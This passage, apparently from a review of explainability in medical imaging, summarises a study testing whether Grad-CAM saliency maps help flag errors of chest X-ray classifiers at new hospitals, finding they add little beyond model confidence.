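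In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) directly tested whether a badly placed map is a sign of a wrong diagnosis, which the evidence above does not establish. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from one American hospital. They checked 303,768 decisions by each network on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms.

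To summarise each map in one number, they calculated

enrichment = (share of the map inside the chest) / (share of the picture that the chest covers)

A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. If misplaced maps were a sign of error, false alarms would have lower enrichment than correct findings. The table shows how well enrichment and the model's confidence separated the two for DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps. A score of 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector that the researchers had adjusted at the first hospital.

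| Hospital | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Effect of adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was informative only in Hanoi, and there it made the combined detector worse. At the training hospital, false alarms had slightly more concentrated maps than correct findings, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of a false alarm. In Hanoi, correct findings had the more concentrated maps. Adjusting the detector with local data removed the harm but did not clearly improve detection of false alarms. It somewhat improved detection of missed findings, raising the score by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four cases outside the training hospital.

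Chapagai and colleagues explain why a map may add so little to the model's prediction. In DenseNet-121, the values in the Grad-CAM map, before negative ones are removed, sum to the class score, up to a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the decision is in the image, but doesn't provide an independent check on the decision. When the model confidently reports a disease that isn't there, the strong evidence behind its score is usually inside the chest, as it is for a real disease.

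Enrichment is a crude summary, however, because a map that marks a healthy part of the lung scores as well as one that marks a tumour. A radiologist would notice the difference. The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether a specialist would catch more errors with the maps. The experiments with clinicians that these papers cite are not encouraging. Arun and colleagues cite one in which adding maps to a model's predictions did not improve clinicians' performance. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.
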